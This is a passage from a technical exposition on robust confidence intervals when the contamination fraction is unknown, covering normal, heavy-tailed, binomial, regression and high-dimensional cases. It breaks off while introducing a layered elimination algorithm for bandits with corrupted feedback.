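Neither the median nor Lepski-type selection can supply an interval by itself, because both have error bounds that contain ε (3f(ε) for Lepski-type selection). Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) conclude in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* that no such bound can be turned into a valid interval when ε is unknown.

Contamination can also invalidate general-purpose methods that don't use an error bound, such as HulC. HulC splits the data into parts, computes an estimate from each part, and reports the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the range from six parts misses θ only when all six err on the same side, which has a probability of 3%. But if 5% of 10,000 observations lie far to the right, the median of each part exceeds θ about 98% of the time, so in about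 89% of samples all six medians exceed θ and the interval misses it. Using more parts would fix this, but the necessary number depends on ε.

Universal inference, another general method, keeps every θ whose likelihood is not too far below that of a fitted value. Under Huber's model, the likelihood depends on ε and the contaminating distribution Q, both unknown. A robust version needs neither, but it covers the centre of the clean distribution closest to the contaminated one instead of θ. With enough data, its interval can shrink to a point other than θ.

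### Coverage and length at different fractions

Luo and Gao cap ε at 0.05 for their main result. An interval has adaptive coverage of 95% if it contains θ with probability at least 95% for every θ, every Q and every ε up to 0.05.

The best possible length at a true contamination fraction ε is the smallest r for which some interval with adaptive coverage is shorter than r in at least 95% of samples, whatever θ and Q are. The interval must therefore keep its coverage under contamination of up to 5%, but its length is measured at the true ε, which may be lower.

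This best length is at least the length achievable when ε is known, and at most the length needed when ε is always assumed to be 5%. If it equalled the lower bound, not knowing ε wouldn't lengthen the interval at all, whereas at the upper bound, using the data to adapt to ε wouldn't shorten it.

Luo and Gao show that for normal data it equals neither. When ε is known, the best length is of the same order as the best possible error, 1/√n + ε. When ε is unknown, it is of order

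1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

where the last term is zero at ε = 0. Even then the logarithm of n remains. Going from 10,000 clean observations to a million reduces 1/√n from 0.01 to 0.001, but it reduces 1/√(log n) only from 0.33 to 0.27. To halve the length, the analyst has to raise the sample size to roughly its fourth power, whereas someone who knows that the data are clean only has to quadruple it.

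Although this is bad, it is better than statisticians had reason to expect. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* points out that in many other problems with nested models, confidence sets can't adapt to the unknown quantity at all.

### Two estimates from the tails

The interval uses the fact that normal tails have a known shape. Choose a number t and let τ = 1 − Φ(t), the share of clean observations that lie more than t above θ. Then compute two estimates:

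- R(t) is the value that a share 2τ of the observations exceed, minus t.
- L(t) is the value that a share 2τ of the observations fall below, plus t.

If the share were τ instead of 2τ, R(t) and L(t) would both equal θ in a large clean sample. Doubling the share allows for contaminants and sampling error, but it also lowers R(t) and raises L(t). On clean data, R(t) is therefore about 0.7/t below θ, and L(t) is above θ by the same amount. For example, at t = 2 the share 2τ is 4.55%, and 4.55% of clean observations exceed θ + 1.69, so R(2) is θ + 1.69 − 2 = θ − 0.31.

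Luo and Gao prove that, with a probability of at least 95%,

R(t) ≥ θ − 2/t and L(t) ≤ θ + 2/t

for all t from 1.6 up to a limit t_max that depends only on n. This means that θ lies between L(t) − 2/t and R(t) + 2/t for every such t. The analyst computes both limits for every t in the range and reports the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The formula doesn't contain ε, and computing it requires little more than sorting the data.

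The upper end of the range is the t for which τ equals 1.36/√n, the usual 95% margin for observed shares. It is 2.21 for 10,000 observations and 3.00 for a million. With fewer than about 615 observations, the upper end is below 1.6, so there is no t to use.

### Why contamination can't break the bound

The upper limit R(t) + 2/t would be wrong only if R(t) were far too low, which requires too few observations in the upper tail. Under Huber's model, contamination can add observations there but can't remove any.

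With t = 2 and 10,000 observations, the bound fails only if R(2) is below θ − 1, which means at most 4.55% of the observations exceed θ + 1. But 15.9% of clean observations do, and at least 95% of the data are clean, so the expected share is at least 15.1%. Sampling error can lower that by about 1.4 percentage points, to about 13.7%, which is still three times the 4.55% at which the bound could fail.

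If the contaminants are far to the right, R(2) rises, possibly without limit. The upper limit is then useless but still correct.

The same argument works for every t in the range. Moving a threshold from θ + t to θ + t − 2/t multiplies the share of clean observations above it by at least e^(2−2/t²). This factor is 3.4 at t = 1.6 and grows with t, so more than 3τ remains even if only 95% of the data are clean. The quantile accounts for 2τ of this, and the last τ covers the sampling error. The margin of 1.36/√n holds at all thresholds at once, so using many values of t doesn't increase the risk of a mistake.

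### How the interval finds the right t

A large t is better if the data are clean, because 2/t is then small. But it also makes τ small, so a few contaminants in the tail can spoil the estimate. R(t) stays at or below θ as long as no more than a share 2τ of the observations exceed θ + t. Clean observations account for at most τ of this share, so there is room for the contaminants and the sampling error if

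τ ≥ ε + 1.36/√n.

Let t_ε be the largest t that satisfies this condition. At t_ε the upper limit is at most θ + 2/t_ε and the lower limit is at least θ − 2/t_ε, so the interval for t_ε has length at most 4/t_ε. The analyst doesn't know t_ε but doesn't need to, because the reported interval lies inside the interval for every t and is therefore also no longer than 4/t_ε.

The method is simpler than Lepski-type selection because every t gives correct limits, and a badly chosen t only makes the interval wide. In Lepski-type selection, an estimate computed at too low a contamination level can be badly wrong, and the selection rule must detect this.

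The limits below are for 10,000 observations with θ = 0, assuming every observed share equals its expected value. In the contaminated case, 3% of the data lie far to the right.

| t | Share 2τ | Upper limit, clean data | Lower limit, 3% contaminated | Upper limit, 3% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 11.0% | 0.88 | −0.86 | 1.04 |
| 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.77 | −0.76 | 1.03 |
| 2.0 | 4.6% | 0.69 | −0.68 | 1.15 |
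| 2.2 | 2.8% | 0.62 | −0.61 | none |

On clean data the largest t is best, and the interval runs from −0.62 to 0.62. With 3% contamination, the upper limit at t = 2.2 falls among the outliers because 2τ is smaller than 3%. The best upper limit is about 1.02, at a t between 1.7 and 1.8. The lower tail contains no contaminants, so the largest t is still best there. The interval runs from −0.61 to 1.02, and computing it doesn't require an estimate of ε.

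The interval is empty if the highest lower limit is above the lowest upper limit. This happens in at most 5% of samples if no more than 5% of the data are contaminated, so an empty interval is a reason to doubt the contamination cap or the normal model.

### How long the intervals are in practice

At ε = 0, the guaranteed bound 4/t_ε is about 1.8 for 10,000 observations and 1.3 for a million, while the textbook interval for clean data has lengths of 0.039 and 0.0039. The analyst would need about 75 billion observations to halve the bound from 1.8 to 0.9.

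The guarantee allows for sampling error large enough to use up all the slack in both tails. Such error is rare, and on clean data the interval is typically about 1.2 long for 10,000 observations and 0.9 for a million.

Even the typical length is long compared with that of the simplest alternative, which is to assume 5% contamination and put the corresponding error limit on either side of the median. With 10,000 observations that limit is 0.102, so the interval is only 0.20 long. Its length can't fall below 0.13 however large the sample, so the tail interval must eventually become shorter. By my calculation, on clean data that takes more than 10¹⁷⁰ observations.

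The theorem is correct, but it concerns the order of the interval's length, and Luo and Gao chose constants that make the proof short. The allowance of 2/t is far larger than 5% contamination requires. At t = 2.2, it would still be valid if 38% of the data were contaminated.

A less wasteful interval follows from the same argument. For any threshold x, the expected share of observations above x is at least 0.95 times the share that N(θ,1) puts there. The analyst can therefore reject a candidate θ if, at some x, the observed share plus 1.36/√n falls short of this minimum. The same check applies to the observations below x. The candidates that pass at every x form an interval, and it has adaptive coverage for the same reason as before. These are the lengths on clean data:

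| Interval | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval, valid only if ε = 0 | 0.039 | 0.0039 |
| Median with the error limit for 5% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Luo and Gao, guaranteed | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Luo and Gao, typical | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Check at every threshold, typical | 0.17 | 0.074 |

The last interval is about four times as long as the textbook one at 10,000 observations and 19 times as long at a million. These ratios measure the effect of not knowing ε more realistically than the guaranteed bound does. The ratio keeps growing, because another hundredfold increase in the data would shorten this interval only to 0.048 while the textbook interval would shrink by a factor of ten.

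### Why no method can do much better

Suppose the data are clean and come from N(0,1). An interval with adaptive coverage has to include any other centre r for which 5% contamination could have produced almost the same data. The question is how large r can be.

To make 0.95·N(r,1) + 0.05·Q₀ equal N(0,1), the contaminating distribution needs the density

q₀(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r).

This integrates to one but isn't a density, because q₀ is negative wherever φ(x−r) exceeds φ(x) by more than about 5%. With r = 0.01, this is every x above 5.13. A normal curve with a higher centre always has a heavier upper tail, and adding contaminants can't make that tail lighter.

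An infinite sample would therefore show that the centre isn't 0.01, but a finite one may not, because only one clean observation in 7 million lies above 5.13. For r = 0.005 the critical point is 10.26, and only one clean observation in about 2 × 10²⁴ exceeds it. The critical point is at a distance of roughly 0.05/r, and the normal tail falls off exponentially in the square of that distance. The most extreme clean observations in a sample of size n lie at a distance of order √(log n), so the sample can rule out a value of r only if r is at least of order 1/√(log n).

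Luo and Gao make this precise by cutting off the troublesome tail. They pick a t, remove the part of N(r,1) that lies above r + t, rescale the rest, and use the result in place of N(r,1) when they define q₀:

q₀(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r)/Φ(t) for x ≤ r + t, and q₀(x) = 20φ(x) beyond that.

The density now only has to be checked up to r + t, where it is nonnegative if

0.95 · exp(tr + r²/2) ≤ Φ(t).

However, the contaminated distribution no longer matches N(0,1) exactly. The total variation distance between them is 0.95·(1−Φ(t)). Choosing t so that 1−Φ(t) = 0.05/n keeps the distance between the distributions of whole samples of size n to at most 0.05. For 10,000 observations, this gives t = 4.42 and r = 0.0116.

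Any interval with 95% adaptive coverage contains r with probability at least 95% on the contaminated data. Clean data have almost the same distribution, so the interval contains r with probability at least 90% on clean data. It must also contain 0 with probability at least 95% on clean data. With probability at least 85%, an interval computed from clean data therefore contains both 0 and r, so its length is at least r.

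With 10,000 observations, this argument gives a lower bound of 0.0116 on the interval's length. The textbook interval's length is 0.039, so the argument doesn't prove that the interval has to be longer than the textbook one at that sample size. With a million observations, the lower bound is 0.0096, about two and a half times the textbook length, and the shortest possible length is between 0.0096 and roughly 0.074.

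When the data are contaminated, the match can be exact. Luo and Gao place the contaminants, a fraction ε of the data, around √(log(1/ε)), where they supply the extra upper-tail observations that a higher centre would produce. At ε = 0.01, the contaminants are around 2.15, and the resulting distribution can also be written as 5% contamination around any centre up to about 0.044, so no sample size can rule these centres out. Someone who knew that ε is 0.01 could shorten the interval to a length of 0.025. This construction gives the term 1/√(log(1/ε)), which doesn't shrink as n grows.

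### The equivalent testing problem

Both halves of the theorem rely on a test between two descriptions of the data. The first has centre θ and 5% contamination, and the second has centre θ − r or θ + r and contamination fraction ε.

A short interval gives a good test, which rejects θ whenever the interval excludes it. If the interval has 95% adaptive coverage, the test wrongly rejects θ in at most 5% of samples. If the interval is also no longer than r in 95% of samples at the fraction ε, the test wrongly keeps θ in at most 10% of samples. So if no test can separate the two descriptions at distance r, no valid interval can reliably be shorter than r.

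Conversely, the analyst can run a test for every θ and every ε up to the cap and keep each θ that no test rejects. For normal data, the test counts the observations above θ − r + t. This count must be large if θ is the true centre, even with 5% contamination, but can't be large if the true centre is θ − r and ε is small. With r = 2/t, the remaining values of θ form the interval built from R(t) and L(t).

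*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* uses the simplest such test, clean data against 5% contamination around another centre, to determine how the best length depends on the confidence level. If the interval may miss θ with probability α, the term 1/√(log n) becomes

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(n/log(1/α))).

Raising the confidence level therefore increases Luo and Gao's guaranteed bound only slightly. With 10,000 clean observations, going from 95% to 99.9% raises the bound from 1.81 to 1.94, or 7%, while the textbook interval becomes 68% longer.

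### Is coverage for every Q too much to ask?

One might object that Q₀ was chosen to make the problem hard and that real errors are not arranged to look like clean data. An interval that only had to cover θ under realistic contamination could be much shorter.

Despite its unusual formula, Q₀ could look like a batch of records from a slightly different population. With 10,000 observations and r = 0.0116, it is close to a normal distribution centred at −0.22, but is slightly narrower than the clean distribution and has a thinner upper tail. The contaminants lower the average by almost exactly as much as the true centre is above zero.

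The analyst also can't rule out this case by looking at the sample, because the contaminated samples are almost indistinguishable from clean ones. Suppose the analyst has a million observations that pass every check and reports the textbook interval, with its margin of 0.002. If the data come from the contaminated distribution with centre 0.0096, the interval almost never contains that centre. Relying on the interval means assuming that Q is not of this kind, or that ε is close to zero.

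Either assumption can be reasonable if something other than the sample supports it. An audit of similar records, for example, might justify a cap lower than 5%. Without such support, the analyst can report the median with error limits for several assumed levels of contamination. With 10,000 observations, the limits are 0.034 for clean data, 0.047 for up to 1% contamination and 0.102 for up to 5%. Each interval is valid only if the true contamination doesn't exceed its assumed level, so readers have to decide which level they believe.

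An assumption about Q can come from knowing how the data were produced. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, consider mean-shift contamination, where only the centres of the bad observations are wrong. In their example, a laboratory sequences single cells. Cells of the wrong type may get into the sample, but the instrument measures every cell with the same kind of error. On clean data, the best adaptive interval has length of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 observations and 0.03 for a million, ignoring constants. This is still much longer than 1/√n, but it shrinks far faster than 1/√(log n).

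Wang and colleagues also prove that an interval with adaptive coverage for every Q can't achieve this shorter length, even when the contamination is of the mean-shift kind. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to trust the measurements before computing the interval. Someone who ran the experiment may have good reason to trust them, but someone who received only the final data usually doesn't.

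## How assumptions change the cost of an adaptive interval

For normal data with a known variance, the interval shrinks at the rate 1/√(log n) instead of 1/√n when ε is unknown. With slightly heavier tails, an adaptive interval stops shrinking at some point, however much clean data the analyst collects. But for the slopes of a regression with clean predictors, not knowing ε widens the interval by at most a constant factor.

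One condition explains many of these results. Suppose the clean data have density f and centre 0, and the interval must allow for 5% contamination. Even unlimited clean data can't rule out another centre r if

0.95 · f(x−r) ≤ f(x) for every x,

because contaminants can then make up the difference between the two sides.

### Tail shape

The Laplace distribution has density f(x) = ½e^(−|x|), so its tails fall off more slowly than normal ones. The ratio f(x−r)/f(x) never exceeds e^r, and the condition therefore holds for every r up to ln(20/19), or about 0.051. Luo and Gao give the contaminating distribution explicitly. If Q has density

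q(x) = 10e^(−|x|) − 9.5e^(−|x−r|),

then 0.95·Laplace(r,1) + 0.05·Q is exactly Laplace(0,1). Nothing about Q looks suspicious. At r = 0.051, 97.5% of the contaminants lie below zero, where they have the same shape as the lower half of the clean data.

The two descriptions produce identical data, so no sample size can distinguish them, and by symmetry the same is true of r = −0.051. An adaptive interval must therefore contain both −0.051 and 0.051 in at least 90% of clean samples, so it is at least 0.10 long in those samples. With a million observations, someone who knows that the data are clean needs an interval only 0.0039 long. Adapting to ε gains little here, because the median with the margin for 5% contamination gives an interval 0.108 long in very large samples, only about 5% longer than the minimum for any adaptive interval.

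Normal data behave differently because shifting a normal curve to the right by r multiplies its density at x by e^(rx−r²/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Observations far out in the tail are therefore strong evidence about the centre, whereas for Laplace data an observation at 10 gives no more evidence about r than one at 1.

Luo and Gao turn this into a rule for symmetric densities with a single peak and well-behaved tails. Find the point that a share of about 1/n + ε of the clean observations exceed. Then see how much further out the density has fallen by a constant factor. That distance gives the order of the best adaptive length. These are the results for clean data, ignoring constants:

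| Shape of the clean data | Order of the length | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t or Laplace | constant | – | – |
| Normal | 1/√(log n) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Density proportional to exp(−x⁴) | 1/(log n)^(3/4) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Density proportional to exp(−1/(1−x²)) between −1 and 1 | 1/(log n)² | 0.012 | 0.0052 |
| Average of three uniform variables | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 | 0.010 |
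| Uniform | 1/n | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

For densities proportional to exp(−|x|^b) with b above 1, the adaptive interval's length is of order (1/log n + 1/log(1/ε))^((b−1)/b), which gives the normal rate when b = 2. For b of 1 or less, the length is constant. For the average of k uniform variables, it is of order (1/n + ε)^(1/k). Not knowing ε doesn't lengthen the interval for the uniform distribution, because a slightly wrong candidate centre would place many observations just beyond an edge of the true distribution, where the sample has almost none.

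When the analyst knows ε, tail shape has little effect on the best interval length, which is of order 1/√n + ε for all but a few of these shapes. The exceptions have unusually sharp peaks or edges, and their centre can be estimated from clean data at a different rate.

The normal rate therefore depends on an assumption about tails that real data may not satisfy. A t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks close to normal, but under the condition above, an adaptive interval for it must have a length of at least about 0.06. If an analyst wrongly treats such data as normal with variance 1, the interval remains valid, because this t distribution is a mixture of 95.2% N(0,1) and 4.8% contamination. But the interval doesn't shrink to zero, because the heavy tails count as contamination.

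### Counts

Cho, Luo and Gao study the binomial case, where each observation is the number of successes in m trials with success probability p. When m = 1, a sample shows only the share of successes, s. If up to 5% of the data are bad, p can be anywhere from (s−0.05)/0.95 to s/0.95. This range is 0.474 to 0.526 for s = 0.5 and 0 to 0.0105 for s = 0.01. Because the range is much shorter for rare events, it makes sense to judge an interval separately at each p, as Cho, Luo and Gao do.

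More trials per observation help but don't remove the limit. The ratio between two binomial distributions is largest when all the trials succeed or all fail, and it is finite in both cases. With m = 10 and p = 0.5, a range of about 0.005 remains even with unlimited clean data.

### An unknown variance

The normal interval shrinks only if the analyst knows the variance of the clean data exactly. Suppose the data are clean and come from N(0,1), but the analyst can't exclude a standard deviation of 0.975. A normal density with that standard deviation has thinner tails, so when multiplied by 0.95 it fits under the N(0,1) density even if its centre is 0.051 away. An adaptive interval then can't be shorter than 0.10, about the same as for Laplace data. Even with only 0.1% uncertainty in the standard deviation, centres up to 0.014 away remain possible however large the sample.

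A robust estimate of the standard deviation σ doesn't solve this. Its relative error is only of order 1/√n + ε, but an analyst who doesn't know ε has to allow for the error at 5% contamination, which is more than enough to cause the problem. Luo and Gao prove that the best length is of order σ even if the analyst knows σ to within a factor of two. If the analyst knows ε, an unknown σ doesn't affect the rate.

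### The cap on the contamination fraction

So far the interval has had to allow for 5% contamination. For normal data with a known variance and a general cap c, Luo and Gao find that the best length is of order

1/√n + c/√(log(nc² + e)) + c/√(log(c/ε + e)),

where e is 2.718 and the last term is zero at ε = 0. The cap multiplies both contamination terms, while the sample size enters them only through a logarithm. Starting from 10,000 clean observations and a cap of 5%, halving the cap reduces the second term by 38%, and collecting a hundred times as much data reduces it by 35%.

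If c is of order 1/√n, every term is of order 1/√n and the cost of not knowing ε disappears. The interval that checks every threshold shows this in actual lengths. On clean data it typically has these lengths:

| Cap | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.092 | 0.024 |
| 0.1% | 0.071 | 0.0091 |
| 0 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |

For 10,000 observations, 1/√n is 1%, and a cap at that level makes the interval only about a third longer than it would be with a cap of zero. For a million observations, the cap must be 0.1% for the same result, so a larger sample requires better outside evidence about its quality.

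The cap can also be higher than 1/√n without affecting the rate, as long as it is at most a constant multiple of 1/√n + ε. For example, if an audit shows that between 1% and 2% of the records are wrong, the analyst can assume 2%, and the interval will be longer by at most a constant factor.

The cap can also be higher than 5%. Luo and Gao get the same rate for a cap of 49% by using larger allowances and intersecting the result with a fixed-width interval around the median. With a cap of 99%, a single interval no longer works, because the contaminants could form a convincing second group anywhere on the line. The analyst can still report several intervals, one of which contains θ. To find them, Luo and Gao look for points with at least 0.5% of the sample within a distance of 2, and keep as many as possible that are more than 4 apart. There can be at most 200 of these, since their neighbourhoods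 don't overlap. The one-sided bounds from the tails then narrow the list. These bounds hold even at 99% contamination, but with the published constants they require about 1.8 billion observations.

### Contamination that removes good observations

The adaptive interval for normal data relies on the assumption that contamination doesn't remove observations from a tail. Total variation contamination can remove data this way, as when a sensor fails to record some of its highest readings.

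Clean data from N(0,1) are then compatible with every centre r between −0.125 and 0.125, because N(r,1) is within 5% of N(0,1) in total variation distance over that range. An adaptive interval therefore can't be shorter than 0.25. In large samples, the median with a margin for 5% contamination achieves almost exactly this length, so a more elaborate method isn't worthwhile. Luo and Gao point out that an analyst who knows ε still gets a length of order 1/√n + ε, as in Huber's model.

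This also limits the adaptive interval's use against an adversary who can replace observations, because replacing a good observation removes it, and the guarantee for Huber's model doesn't cover removal.

### Contamination that only shifts the centre

Adaptation is much cheaper under mean-shift contamination, where bad observations have the same normal noise as good ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, for noise with a known variance of 1, the best adaptive length is of order

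n^(−1/4) + √ε/√L,

where L is the larger of 1 and log(enε²). An analyst who knows ε can achieve 1/√n + ε/√L. With a million observations and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 0.074 and 0.005, ignoring constants.

A short calculation explains the exponent of 1/4. Suppose the true centre is r and 5% of the data are contaminants centred at −19r. The average of the data is then 0, as it would be for clean data from N(0,1). But the spread of the centres raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 19r². Because the analyst knows the noise variance, the excess is evidence of contamination. The sampling error of the variance is about √(2/n), so the excess is hard to detect until r is of order n^(−1/4). The excess equals one standard error at r = 0.027 for 10,000 observations and at r = 0.0086 for a million.

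The interval of Wang and colleagues uses the same noise-corrected cosine and sine averages as Kotekal and Gao's point estimator. Call them C and S for a candidate centre μ and a frequency ω. If μ is correct and at least half the data are clean, that half contributes exactly ½ to C and nothing to S. The other half can contribute a vector of length at most ½. Apart from sampling error, this means

(C − ½)² + S² ≤ ¼.

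On clean data, a candidate that is off by r exceeds the limit by about ω²r²/2. This excess is detectable only if it is larger than the sampling noise, which is of order 1/√n, so the smallest detectable r is again of order n^(−1/4). The method checks each candidate at about log n frequencies and keeps those that pass every check. Because sines and cosines repeat, some distant candidates would also pass, so the method searches only within a coarse interval that allows for the maximum contamination.

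If the noise variance is unknown, excess variance is no longer evidence of contamination, since a smaller noise variance could offset it. The contaminants can also match the third moment (the average cube of the data), so the first reliable difference is in the fourth moment. That difference is of order r⁴, so the best length is at least of order n^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, this is 0.32 for 10,000 observations and 0.18 for a million. Wang and colleagues give a method that achieves this order on clean data if the cap is at most one third. With a higher cap, the contaminants can match the fourth moment too, and no method can achieve n^(−1/8). The interval still shrinks as n grows, which is impossible in Huber's model when the variance is unknown.

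### Regression with clean predictors

Not knowing ε does not change the rate for the slopes of a linear regression if contamination affects only the noise and is independent of the predictors. The shortest possible interval for a slope then has length of order 1/(√n(1−ε)), and *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* gives an interval that achieves this order without requiring ε.

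With a single predictor x, response y and no intercept, the idea is simple. For a candidate slope b, compute

Z(b) = the average of x · sign(xb − y).

At the true slope, the sign depends only on the noise, which is independent of x. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, Z has mean zero whatever the noise distribution. If x is standard normal, the standard deviation of Z is at most 1/√n. The analyst can therefore keep every b for which Z(b) lies between −1.96/√n and 1.96/√n. These limits don't depend on ε or Q, so the analyst doesn't need to know either to get valid coverage.

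Contamination affects only the interval's length. When b is off by r, distant outliers keep their signs, but the clean observations move Z by about 0.8(1−ε)r. With 10,000 observations and standard normal noise, the interval is about 0.05 long on clean data, 0.10 if half the responses are distant outliers and 0.49 if 90% are. The least-squares interval is 0.039 long on clean data but has no protection against outliers.

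A location problem has no counterpart to this symmetry, so no feature of the sample is certain to average zero at the true θ.

With several predictors, the method first removes the influence of the other predictors from both the response and the predictor of interest. It also replaces the sign with a smooth function, so that small errors in the first step have little effect. The guarantee requires p²/(n(1−ε)⁴) to be small, where p is the number of predictors, and it is an open question whether a smaller sample would suffice. In simulations with 20 predictors, 200 or 1,000 observations and up to 80% contamination, the interval's coverage was always above 95%. Bootstrapping a robust regression also performed well, but its coverage tended to fall below 95% and it took 25 to 180 times as much computing time.

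The paper also tests the method on Boston housing prices. Of the 11 predictors in its results table, eight are significant at the 5% level with least squares and six with the new method. When each response has a 10% chance of receiving a very large error, four are still significant with the new method: crime, pupil–teacher ratio, access to highways and number of rooms.

The width of an adaptive interval can shrink to zero only if the contamination is limited to the responses and doesn't depend on the predictors. Otherwise, the interval has to allow for different slopes that can produce data that look the same. If the contamination can also affect the predictors, data with a slope of 0.01 and one third contamination can be identical to clean data with a slope of 0. If it affects only the responses but can depend on the predictors, data with a slope of 0.07 and 40% contamination can look like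 clean data with a slope of 0. In both examples, the uncontaminated part of the contaminated data also has a slightly smaller spread than the clean data.

### Many dimensions

In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Gao, Kane and Luo extended the theory to the centre of a normal vector with d independent components of variance 1. The interval becomes a confidence set, and its size is its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* proves that at a fixed confidence level the best diameter is of order

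1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

If ε were known, the rate would be √(d/n) + ε. For clean data with a million observations in 100 dimensions, the adaptive rate is 0.33 and the known-ε rate is 0.01, ignoring constants. The adaptive rate depends on the dimension only through n/d, so it is the same as for 10,000 observations in one dimension.

The construction reduces the problem to one dimension by projecting the data onto a line in each direction and computing the one-sided bound from the tail of the projected values. Each bound excludes all centres on one side of a flat boundary, and the confidence set consists of the centres that no bound excludes. The proof makes a generous allowance for sampling error so that the bounds hold in all directions at once, and with its constants the method needs at least 30 million observations per dimension.

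The more fundamental difficulty is computing time, because handling all of the infinitely many directions takes time that grows exponentially with d. Fast algorithms can estimate the centre at close to the best rate without knowing ε, but the paper gives evidence that no fast algorithm can produce the best confidence set.

The evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages instead of individual observations. Each query specifies a function with values between −1 and 1, and the answer is the function's average over the data distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. Each query can depend on earlier answers. An analyst can compute these answers from about 1/τ² observations, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample. The number of queries serves as a proxy for computing time. Many common methods work this way, including those based on moments and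 many versions of gradient descent.

The paper proves that a statistical-query algorithm that achieves a diameter of order 1/√m needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a tolerance so small that the sample size must be d raised to a multiple of m. The proof hides the contamination in one unknown direction. The contaminated data match the first m moments of clean data along that direction and are exactly normal in all perpendicular directions. A query that isn't closely aligned with the hidden direction reveals almost nothing, and in high dimensions there are too many directions to try.

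An algorithm in the same paper matches this trade-off. It uses about d^m observations and a running time of d^(O(m)), meaning d raised to at most a constant multiple of m:

1. Estimate the centre with a fast robust method, using separate data.
2. For each contamination level δ on a grid, check whether the observations can be reweighted, ignoring at most a share δ of them, so that their low-order moments match those of a normal distribution around the estimate.
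3. Take the smallest δ that works and report a ball around the estimate. The smaller δ is, the more moments had to match and the smaller the ball.

The resulting diameter has the best possible order plus an extra term of order 1/√m. Halving this term requires multiplying m by four, which in 100 dimensions raises the number of observations from 100^m to 100^(4m). The algorithm is also far from practical for small m, because its published constants make the radius at least 22/√m. A radius below 1 would require m to be nearly 500.

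A statistical-query bound doesn't rule out every fast algorithm, because an algorithm that uses individual observations may avoid the obstacle. In the standard example, each observation consists of a string of bits and a label showing whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. Finding the hidden set takes exponentially many statistical queries, but if the data contain no errors, an analyst can treat each observation as an equation and solve the system quickly. It is still unknown whether a comparable shortcut exists for adaptive confidence sets.

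### Comparison of the settings

The table gives the best interval length up to a constant factor. Unless otherwise noted, contamination follows Huber's model, the cap on it is a small constant such as 5%, and the variance of normal data is known. L is the larger of 1 and log(enε²).

| Setting | Length with known ε | Length with unknown ε |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1/√n + ε | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
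| Normal, cap of order 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Normal, unknown variance | 1/√n + ε | constant |
| Laplace or Student t | 1/√n + ε | constant |
| Average of k uniform variables, k ≥ 3 | 1/√n + ε | (1/n + ε)^(1/k) |
| Binomial, fixed number of trials and fixed p between 0 and 1 | 1/√n + ε | constant |
| Normal, total variation contamination | 1/√n + ε | constant |
| Normal, mean-shift contamination | 1/√n + ε/√L | n^(−1/4) + √ε/√L |
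| Normal, mean-shift contamination, unknown variance | 1/√n + ε/√L | at least n^(−1/8) |
| Regression slope, contaminated noise, clean predictors | 1/(√n(1−ε)) | 1/(√n(1−ε)) |
| Normal vector in d dimensions | √(d/n) + ε | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
| Normal vector, algorithm with running time d^(O(m)) | √(d/n) + ε, up to logarithmic factors | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) + 1/√m |

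## Learning step by step from partly corrupted feedback

In the earlier sections, the data were complete before the analysis began. A learner that sees only the results of the actions it chooses partly determines its own data, so a few false observations at the start can keep it from collecting the ones that would correct them. It can still adapt to an unknown amount of corruption with a moderate loss in performance, as long as whoever corrupts the feedback can't see the learner's choice first.

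### Corruption budgets and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. For example, a program might choose which of two versions of a help page to show each visitor, then receive the visitor's rating of that version. Version A is helpful to 60% of visitors and version B to 40%, but the program isn't given these rates. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Here, each showing of B adds 0.2 helpful ratings to the regret on average.

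Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an adversary who can alter the rewards. The adversary knows how likely the learner is to pick each option in the next round, but not which one it will pick. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, and the budget C limits the total corruption over all T rounds.

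Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so corrupting a share ε of the rounds uses at most εT of the budget. C/T therefore corresponds to ε. With 10 million visitors, corrupting 1% of the rounds gives a C of up to 100,000. But C/T doesn't reflect when the corruption happens. The adversary can use the whole budget at the start, when the learner has few observations and all of them may be false.

### Margins that are too wide or too narrow

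A standard method shows the options in turn and drops one for good when its average rating is clearly worse. "Clearly" means that the two averages differ by more than the sum of their margins. For an option with n ratings, the margin is

√(ln(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n,

where K is the number of options and δ the accepted probability of failure. The second term is the most that a corruption of C can shift the average. For two options, 10 million visitors and δ = 5%, the logarithm is 20.5.

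If the feedback is clean and the website assumes C = 0, it drops B after about 2,050 ratings of each version and loses about 410 helpful ratings. If it instead assumes C = 100,000, it needs about 1.05 million ratings of each version and loses about 209,000 helpful ratings.

Assuming C = 0 is much worse if the assumption is false. Suppose the adversary makes every early rating of A unhelpful and every early rating of B helpful. The website then drops A after about 82 ratings of each version. The adversary has to change only 60% of these ratings, or about 100. The website never shows A again and loses about two million helpful ratings. In a fixed sample of 10 million ratings, 100 false ones could shift the average by at most 0.00001.

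### The layered elimination algorithm

Lykouris and colleagues' solution does not need C. It runs many copies of the elimination method, called layers, at different speeds:

1. Set up about log₂ T layers, each with its own averages and its own list of remaining options. For 10 million visitors there are 23.
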